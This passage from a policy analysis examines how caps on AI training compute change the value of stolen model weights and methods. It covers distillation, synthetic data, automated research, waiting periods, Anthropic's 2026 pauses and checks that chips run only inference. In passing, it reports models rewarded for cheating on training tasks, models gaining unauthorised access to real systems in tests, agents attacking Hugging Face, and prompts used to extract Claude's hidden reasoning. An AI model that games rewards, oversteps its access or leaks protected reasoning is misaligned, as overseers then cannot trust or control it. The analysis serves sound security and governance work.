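Methods for running a model include storing its weights in fewer bits, splitting the work better between chips, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Many need no training, so a cap on training compute does not restrict them, but they do make a limit on chips less effective. One estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, based on the falling price of running models, puts efficiency gains at about 3× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. At that rate, methods a year ahead would raise the output of sixteen H100s running the example model from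 about 1.4 billion tokens a day to about 4.2 billion.

Some training methods get more operations per second from the chips without reducing the number of operations a run needs. They help a thief who is limited by hardware, but not one limited by a cap on total FLOP. Gundlach estimates that such improvements contributed only about 1.1× in the small-model contest between 2024 and 2026. They may matter more in runs that have to coordinate thousands of chips.

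Post-training methods need some training but can produce large gains from little compute. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and another that puts the gain for early reasoning models at about 10× on science and mathematics tests. A thief who has such a method but no stolen weights could use it to improve a public model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use methods like these to make public models more capable.

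### Stealing weights and methods together

A thief who steals both the weights and the training recipe can skip pretraining and use the stolen post-training methods immediately. The m × C calculation then applies to the lower cap on later training, which is 10²³ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. An improvement like the one from GPT-4o to o1 might take up to 9 × 10²³ FLOP on the example model, and a post-training recipe nine times as efficient would reduce that to the cap. A thief with only the weights would have to develop such a recipe, while a thief with only the recipe would have to apply it to a weaker public model.

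The methods can also help the thief use the weights well from the start. The owner's notes may describe the training data, the settings that made training unstable, and the areas where the model performs badly. The owner's serving software would reduce the engineering work needed to run an unusual architecture.

A cap affects the stolen pretraining recipe most. The thief could use it in smaller runs, or keep it until the limit ends. After a short pause, the recipe would keep almost all its value. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, methods become only about 13% more efficient in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's announced delay. At the same rate, they become eight times as efficient in two years, and a recipe that its owner has replaced may no longer be worth much. If research slowed during the limit, the recipe would keep its value for longer.

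### Restricting research as well as compute

A fixed cap becomes weaker as methods improve. If they improve 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the example model after two years, even if nobody stole anything. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would subject more ordinary projects and smaller groups of chips to inspection. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning and monitoring some research on AI methods. Forethought quotes them as admitting that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", though they consider it necessary to prevent superintelligence. Barnett likewise argues that compute caps probably need to be paired with legal measures that slow progress in methods.

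A research ban would leave spies fewer new methods to steal from the countries that obey it. Thieves would keep the methods they had already stolen, and those methods could become more valuable because fewer discoveries would replace them.

Forethought argues that the case for a ban is weaker if most gains depend on scale. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs kept growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer. A cap on the size of runs would then stay effective for longer than a 3× yearly decline in the compute needed implies, and governments would have less need to control research.

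The same argument counts against restricting research while training runs keep growing. Forethought's example is the AI 2040 plan, under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while progress in methods slowed. Larger runs make the best methods easier to recognise. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, today even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers would be unlikely to overlook it for long.

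Restricting research also has major drawbacks. Barnett accepts that it would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but thinks some delay is worth accepting. A broad ban could also block methods that make models safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models both more useful and better behaved.

Enforcement would be intrusive. If half of the important methods need no more compute than GPT-2 did, inspectors who watch large groups of chips will not see researchers inventing those methods. They would have to monitor the researchers, their papers and their conversations. Even for a company protecting its own secrets with its staff's cooperation, the strictest security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

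Controlling the use of methods is less intrusive than controlling research. The list of approved techniques in Scher and colleagues' draft would let inspectors stop a thief from using a secret pretraining recipe in a large declared run, regardless of who invented it. Inspectors would not see the methods used in runs below 10²² FLOP, so they could not stop the use of a stolen post-training method that works with less compute.

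## Using a stolen model to make another: distillation, training data and automated research

A thief who has the weights can also use the model to help build a new one, by distilling it, generating training data with it or using it to automate research. In each case the thief only runs the stolen model, so the compute it uses does not count toward a training cap. The cap applies when the thief trains the new model.

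### What a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The simplest form is ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by the teacher. Anyone who can buy the teacher's answers can do this.

Someone who has the teacher's weights can use a richer signal. Before a language model picks a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The doctor prescribed", a teacher might give "antibiotics" 40%, "rest" 25% and "painkillers" 15%, and spread the remaining 20% over thousands of others. A customer sees only the word that the teacher picked. A thief can read the whole list and train the student to match it by minimising this quantity:

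loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. For the customer, p is 1 for the chosen word and 0 for the others, so the student can't learn from that example that "rest" was also a good answer. The student learns more per token from the full list of probabilities, though the method is only straightforward if both models split text into tokens in the same way.

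*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same difference in access. Developers who distil their own models can use the teacher's probabilities and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), while outsiders often have only its outputs. According to the brief, an outsider's results depend partly on how many outputs they can collect and partly on how much compute they have to train the student. Stealing the weights largely removes the limit on collecting outputs, but the thief still needs compute to train the student.

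A thief who has the weights can also easily use the teacher to correct the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step, so the student learns from its own mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a model trained this way scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for one trained on ready-made answers. The method took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning, which matters to a thief with limited training compute.

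### The demand for Claude's outputs

Companies have reportedly put considerable effort into distilling strong models whose weights they don't have. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

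By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, and it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the allegation that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then fine-tuned its Qwen models on the results. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

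Most of the detailed evidence comes from American companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers also face complaints about training on other people's work without permission. The volume of requests is still good evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how much the models trained on the responses improved. CNAS infers that distillation works from how much competitive firms spend on it. It concedes that a proper measurement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

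American developers have since made outputs harder to use for distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures cut the data harvested by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These defences do nothing against someone who has the weights, so they make stealing the weights more attractive. A thief could also distil from an unreleased model, whose outputs nobody can buy.

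The advantage is smaller in programming. ChinaTalk points out that when Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train on those actions and use the software's own tests to check the results.

Buying a model's outputs has one advantage over stealing its weights because, as CNAS notes, the teacher model then runs on American chips, which leaves the copier's own chips free for other work. A thief has to run the teacher as well as train the student.

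### How much training the student needs

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February total 130 to 325 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges total less than 4 billion. For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 model.

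The table shows the compute for students trained on different amounts of data, using the example model as the teacher and the same formulas as before. The last column applies the caps in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (10²³ FLOP for existing models, 10²⁴ for new ones).

| Student | Tokens from the teacher | Student's training compute | Teacher's inference compute | Under the draft agreement |
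|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, 50 billion active parameters | 6.4 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Existing model, 50 billion active parameters | 325 billion | 9.8 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval; just under the cap |
| New model, 10 billion active parameters | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; just under the cap |
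| New model, 50 billion active parameters | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Training a student with as many active parameters as the example model would fit under the post-training cap, even with the largest estimate for MiniMax's data. The total compute in the third row exceeds the cap on new models, but over 60% of it is the teacher's inference, which does not count toward the cap.

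Approval could be a bigger obstacle than the cap. Inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and might recognise output from another company's model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

Chips are also a constraint. At the speed assumed earlier for the example model, 125 H100s would take about a month to generate 325 billion tokens, and 16 H100s would take about eight months.

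### How good the student can become

Distillation can produce large gains from little data. According to the Hindustan Times, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The Institute for Progress calculated, according to ChinaTalk, that leading American developers' 16-fold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and that distillation lets those rivals make up about half of that gap. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

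*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, disputes the importance of distillation, arguing that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that even the starting point is optional, though training without it was less efficient. If the post is right, a model that has finished distillation still needs most of the training that a cap restricts.

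The two views are partly compatible. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to the Hindustan Times. A student model can gain some of the results by imitating a teacher model, but surpassing the teacher is harder. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased Zhang as saying that distilling Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake it.

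Catching up is very valuable to a company that is months behind, but a thief with the weights has already caught up and can run the teacher itself. For the thief, distillation is useful mainly for making a model that is cheaper to run. The student in the table's third row would use a fifth as much compute per token as the example model and might fit on far fewer chips. The thief could also use distillation to transfer particular skills to a model of its own, which it could sell with less risk that a secret passphrase would expose the theft.

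### Writing and grading training data

A stolen model can also improve training data it did not write. CNAS describes developers using models to remove duplicates and errors from data, and to grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Some grading requires a very capable model, such as checking whether another model has converted a large program into a different programming language without breaking anything. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria for reinforcement learning.

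These uses of a stolen model are all inference, so none of the compute would count toward the draft agreement's cap on new models. Filtering 16 trillion tokens of text with the example model would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds that cap. A model also processes existing text faster than it generates new text, because the chips can process many tokens at once. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, about 600 H100s could finish the filtering in a month.

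A thief can use the same approach to replace some reinforcement learning. Suppose the example model tries each of a million problems 64 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and the thief keeps one correct attempt at each problem:

- writing the attempts takes 640 billion tokens, or 6.4 × 10²² FLOP;
- training on the 10 billion tokens that remain takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

About 95% of the compute is inference, and the training is well below the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* says that repeating this process works, although it uses compute less efficiently than reinforcement learning. Someone under a training cap might accept the inefficiency because the extra compute is mostly inference, which the cap doesn't limit. Generating the attempts would take about 250 H100s running for a month, so a limit on chips would restrict this process far more than a training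 cap would.

More generated data does not always make a better model. According to the same post, the usual bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are a lack of varied tasks, tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and grading mistakes. A stronger grader helps most with the last. The other two require good engineering, which a thief does not get directly from the weights, although the stolen model could do some of it.

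Regulators could count the compute used to generate training data as training compute, as the European Commission's guidelines do unless the data are public. But a chip does the same work whether it is generating training data or answering customers, so inspectors would need to know what its outputs were used for.

### Using the model as an AI researcher

AI companies already use their models for much of their research. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to build its own training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture and reinforcement learning.

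To improve training methods, a researcher comes up with an idea, writes the code, trains a model to test it, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. A stolen model can do every step except the training, which takes chip time no matter how clever the researcher is. If a thousand copies share a few chips for experiments, most of them will spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

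Experiments can need far more compute than the copies of the model that run them. A thousand copies of the example model, each writing 50 tokens a second, need about 50 H100s. If each copy ran one experiment a day as large as the training of GPT-2, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the experiments would need about 23,000 H100s. Each run would fall below the draft's reporting threshold, so the number of chips would limit the research long before the training cap did.

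One estimate, made with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, is that a tenfold cut in a company's research compute slows its progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The comparison is with a company whose compute stays fixed. The calculation starts from this equation:

dE/dt = T × S

E is the effective compute behind the company's best model, T is the FLOP it spends on training per year, and S is the efficiency of its methods. A better method increases the value of FLOP spent from then on, but does nothing for FLOP already spent. After a tenfold cut, the company keeps its best model and can go on training it, but T is a tenth of what it was, and fewer experiments mean that S grows more slowly. In the long run, the model gives:

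slowdown = 10^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research depends on compute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in direct proportion), and b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If a is 1, the slowdown is the full tenfold. Illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 give a sixfold slowdown.

The estimate assumes that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion. It also assumes that *a* stays constant throughout the tenfold cut, and that compute for experiments matters far more than labour. The value for the importance of compute came from a poll of AI researchers. Treating all training as one continuous run may understate the slowdown, because a company sometimes has to restart from scratch.

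*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes an even stronger assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input to research on methods. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The assumption rules out runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, and the paper acknowledges that others contest it.

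The opposing view is that enough skilled labour can make up for missing compute, because better researchers choose more useful experiments, make fewer mistakes, and stop unpromising runs early. The strongest recent evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. It observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

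That is good evidence that AI labour speeds up a company with plenty of chips. It is weaker evidence about a thief with few chips, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In the formula above, lowering a from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the slowdown from 6 to 3.6. By this formula, a thief short of chips would still fall well behind, even if labour replaced much of the compute for experiments.

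The sixfold estimate is for a cut in total research compute. A cap on individual training runs does not reduce that total, so the estimate is more relevant to chip limits or to rules on the share of compute that a company may spend on research.

### Waiting periods slow the owner

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a different kind of limit on AI research. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

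During the wait, the company continues its research with older models. The wait therefore slows research more if the new model is much better at research than the older ones, and more as AI takes over more of the work. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay. The estimates are for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

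| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions. For comparison, the project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

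A waiting period puts no technical restriction on the weights. A thief who copied a new model on the day its developer finished it could use it for AI research immediately, while the owner waited up to 90 days. Like the other rules for American companies, the waiting period would not bind a foreign intelligence service, and research with a stolen model looks like any other inference.

The head start would be worth less to a thief with few chips. If the thief had a tenth of the owner's research compute and the sixfold estimate held, it would get about as much research done in 90 days as the owner would in 15 days at full pace. The owner would also make progress with its previous model during the wait. A rival with nearly as many chips as the owner could gain much more, and could repeat the gain by stealing each new model.

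### Which routes a training cap closes

A training cap limits distillation by ruling out a new student as large as the example model, but it leaves enough compute to train a smaller one or to pass some of the teacher's skills to an existing model. Lowering the post-training cap would limit distillation further, though training on the 6.4 billion tokens in the table would still fit under any cap above 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

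A thief can use a stolen model to generate and grade training data unless the cap on training compute also counts inference. The cap still limits how much training the thief can do with that data, so selecting the data carefully matters more than producing a lot of it.

Under a cap on training compute, a thief could also use the stolen model to automate research, as long as the experiments are small. The cap restricts the thief when testing a discovery requires a large training run, or when the thief wants to use the discovery to build a full-size model. Discoveries about running a model, and some about post-training, don't require a large run, so the thief could apply them to the stolen weights immediately.

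## How a training limit changes what a theft is worth

A training cap makes stolen weights less useful, because a thief bound by it can't use them as the base for a large new training run. But the same cap also restricts what the thief could build without stealing, so the thief doesn't necessarily gain less from the theft.

### What the thief could do without stealing

The value of a theft is a difference:

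value of theft = what the thief can do with the stolen asset − what it can do without it

Without the theft, the thief might train its own model, download an open-weight one (a model whose developer has published the weights) or pay to use the owner's service. A company that already has an equally good model gains almost nothing by stealing another, however much the owner spent on it.

Suppose a stolen model would be worth $3 billion more to a state than its current best model, and the state could train an equivalent for $1 billion. The theft is then worth about $1 billion in saved training costs, plus something for the time saved. Now suppose a cap forbids the state to train an equivalent or to train the stolen model further. Without further training, the stolen model is worth only $2 billion more than the state's current best. But the theft is now worth that full $2 billion, because the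 state has no other way to get such a model.

The result depends on how much of the benefit remains under the cap. If further training would have supplied $2.5 billion of the $3 billion, only $500 million remains, and the value of the theft falls by half. An intelligence service that wants to run the model against a few targets keeps nearly all of the benefit, so a cap gives it more reason to steal. A company that wants a starting point for its next model loses most of the benefit.

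The example assumes that the state obeys the cap or that inspectors would catch it if it didn't. If the state can train in secret, it can still train its own model instead of stealing one, and the cap adds only the cost of hiding the work.

Stolen training methods can similarly gain value under a cap, because better methods are then the main legal way to get a better pretrained model.

### How far behind the alternatives are

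For most thieves, the best alternative to a stolen American model is a Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and ChinaTalk uses that figure as its starting point. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts it at six to twelve.

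Epoch AI compares models by the date of their public release, but a thief can take a model that its owner has not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the American lead for this reason, bringing it to about nine months. That is a personal estimate, but it is closer to what a thief would gain than the gap between public models.

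Most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a criminal group or a state with no AI industry can get, for free, nearly the same models those companies have. It would still gain roughly seven to nine months of AI progress by stealing the best American weights, if it had the chips to run them.

An average lag can hide large differences between skills. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in programming, where its companies appear to have copied most. If so, stolen weights would add less to a thief's programming ability than the average lag suggests.

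The lag also depends on what American companies do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American companies. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, using methods that others have already proved, and waiting a few months to buy the same training tasks and datasets far more cheaply.

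Anything that prevents drafting (learning from competitors' released models) but not theft makes stolen weights more valuable. If American companies stopped all drafting, the model a thief could otherwise use would be about twice as far behind. Holding models back from release could have a similar effect. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. During those months, outsiders could use the unreleased models only by stealing the weights.

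### Who the limit binds

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a theft depends on whether a limit binds the owner, the thief, both or neither. Suppose the thief's best alternative starts seven months behind the owner's best model, and without a limit each improves by one month of progress per month. A limit halves the pace of whoever it binds. A year later, the thief steals the owner's best model, and the limit stays in force.

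| Who is limited | Owner's progress in the year before the theft | Stolen model's lead over the thief's alternative | Time until the alternative catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Owner only | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Thief only | 12 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Both | 6 months | 7 months | 14 months |

The months depend on the invented starting lag and size of the limit, but the direction of each effect does not.

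A training limit that applies only to the owner of the weights leaves a less capable model to steal, which is part of the AI Futures Project's case for slowing American companies even if China does not slow down. Slowing down also means that security can improve before companies train more capable models. Suppose American companies need another year to secure their weights against a capable state. If they train at half speed, the best model a spy could steal during that year would be six months of full-speed progress ahead of today's, rather than a full year ahead.

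The table probably exaggerates how quickly the thief's alternative to the stolen model would catch up in this case, because a rival that relies on the leader's advances slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. If the gap is four to eight months, that implies China would move at between a third and two-thirds of its normal pace. If halving the American pace cut China's to three-quarters of normal, the stolen model would be no better, but its lead would be four months instead of one and would last a little over five months.

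A training limit that applies only to the thief makes each new model more tempting to steal, because the owner's models keep improving while those the thief can train fall behind. The nearest real example is American export controls, which slow Chinese training by restricting chips. Unlike a training cap, they also restrict how widely China could use a stolen model. Export controls therefore make stolen weights more attractive for a few valuable tasks but less attractive for serving millions of people.

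Open-weight models cap this effect. If developers outside the limit kept publishing models seven months behind the frontier, the thief could download those, and the gap would stay at seven months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so a limit that applied to China would slow the supply of these models for everyone. A criminal group that has never trained a model would then have more reason to steal one.

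When the limit constrains both sides, the gap stays at seven months but takes twice as long to close. The stolen model is six months less advanced than it would be without the limit, which matters if the missing progress includes a dangerous skill. But it stays useful for longer because better models replace it more slowly.

### Slower obsolescence

Stolen weights lose value as the cost of reproducing them falls. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that training costs for a given level of ability fall roughly fourfold a year. For a model that costs C to reproduce today, the cost after t years is:

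cost = C ÷ 4ᵗ

If the cost of reproducing a model falls fourfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to reproduce now would cost $250 million in a year and about $63 million in two. Each year, a thief who would otherwise have trained its own version would save less by stealing the model. If a limit on both sides slowed the fall to twofold a year, the cost would be $500 million after one year and $250 million after two. If methods and chips stopped improving altogether, the cost would stay at $1 billion.

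The rate at which the cost falls before a limit is uncertain. At the 2.8-fold annual rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, the cost after a year would be about $360 million. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it would be $100 million. How much a limit would slow this fall is also uncertain. A cap on single runs still allows small experiments, so it would probably slow the discovery of new methods less than a limit on all research compute would.

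How soon a capped developer could lawfully build an equivalent model also depends on how quickly the compute needed falls. The example model took nine times the compute allowed by the main cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If better methods cut the compute needed to a quarter each year, a training run within the cap could match the model after about 19 months. If they halved it each year, that would take about 38 months, and the stolen weights would have no lawful equivalent until then.

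A training limit would also prolong the value of weights stolen before it began. Someone who copied a leading model just before a two-year freeze would still have a leading model when the freeze ended. Better security during the freeze would protect later models but would not recover the copy.

### Can a leader afford to slow down alone?

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down, use the time for safety work, and speed up again before a rival overtakes it. People disagree about whether the United States should do this, partly because its lead may be short and partly because a theft of model weights could end it at once.

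In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can learn far more from current models than from earlier ones. But Amodei's November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

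A year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Amodei therefore combines slowing down with export controls, which slow China, and with coordination between companies and eventually with China. In the table's terms, this is close to a limit on both sides, except that a shortage of chips limits China instead of a rule. Because the gap remains, the weights are still worth stealing, so the plan also needs much better security.

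Anthropic has made a related argument that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. If so, poorly protected weights are a serious weakness, because a rival that steals them can skip training it lacks the chips to do.

Critics attack the plan from both sides. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Lifland thinks the plan slows AI too little. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small takes many years, more time than any American lead can provide, so the United States should pause research soon and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

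In an example that the AI Futures Project offers with great uncertainty, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk that AI irreversibly takes control from humans, while using a lead carefully cuts that risk to about 40%. The project thinks the United States could gain a year or so at most by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes that the lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier forward after catching up. ChinaTalk also expects a slowdown to cost less than people fear. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses a smaller share of its lead.

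These estimates mostly describe a rival that catches up gradually, but a thief who copies the leader's newest weights catches up at once. If the owner then paused for a year while the thief kept improving at a third to two-thirds of the normal pace, the thief would finish four to eight months ahead. The owner would still have more chips and could probably regain the lead by resuming, but it would first have to know about the theft.

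The AI Futures Project answers the worry about China by saying that the United States could speed up again if it saw China about to pull ahead. Theft weakens this answer because it can make China's progress harder to see. Public models give some warning, but a state that runs stolen weights only for its own staff gives much less, so a leader with weak security may not know how much of its lead remains.

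Poor security also affects when it is best to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when the risks are greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research. But it accepts that extra time with less capable AIs may be worthwhile while companies cannot prevent theft, because rivals then have less to steal. A company could slow down early, improve its defences and still keep most of its lead for a later slowdown.

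The project also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. Nine months is about as long as the larger estimates of China's lag. Chinese companies not bound by the rule could then do research with their newest models, which would be roughly as good as the ones American companies were using for research. Stealing a newer American model would therefore give them a research advantage.

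### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic has slowed parts of its own work several times in 2026, though not always to prevent theft. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two interruptions to reinforcement learning. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because some tasks rewarded cheating. In the summer, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

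Anthropic also began a security effort in April because it had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes large files harder to smuggle out.

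According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic then disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

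The company is using the six-week delay that Amodei announced in his November essay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its training methods.

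The filing and the essay may describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, both give theft as a reason, and six weeks is "more than a month". The dates make this less certain. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company filed in late October, 26 days after the end of the third quarter. A run due to start in November could not already have been a month late by then. If the filing describes a delay the company had decided on but not yet carried out, the two are the same. If the month had already passed, the filing describes an earlier delay or the first part of a longer one. Hindustan Times (2026) and NDTV report the filing but don't say when the pause began or ended.

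The six-week delay departs from what Anthropic had said about acting alone. Firstpost reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued against unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". thezvi reads the October filing as saying that pacing has to happen across the industry. Anthropic may have been willing to delay because six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended commitment to stop.

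The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. His judgement is about competition, so it is compatible with the estimate.

The delay matters to a thief mainly because the next model's weights will not exist until training starts, and the company will then train the model on better-protected machines. If those protections work, the six-week delay could do far more to prevent a theft than you would expect from the two or three days. The protections will not help with any copy already stolen.

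Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This could make a theft more valuable, because rivals cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

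## Verifying that declared chips are not used for training

A training limit makes stolen weights less useful to a state only if the state obeys the limit or expects inspectors to catch it cheating. Inspectors would start with the AI chips the state declared. The simplest rule to check is that these chips may run models but not train them. Checking this is called inference-only verification. A cap on training would be harder to check because inspectors would also have to measure how much training took place.

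Running a stolen model is inference, so it would pass a check that declared chips are not used for training. The check matters for a thief's other plans, all of which involve some training.

### How training and inference differ

Inspectors have to confirm that the work an owner declares was inference and that the chips did nothing else. The second task is harder because inspectors don't know what hidden work to look for.

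Training moves far more data between machines than inference does. In a large training run, many groups of machines each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After every step, they exchange gradients, which are numbers that show how to adjust each weight, so that all the copies change in the same way. During inference, each group can run its copy alone, and little except text goes in and out.

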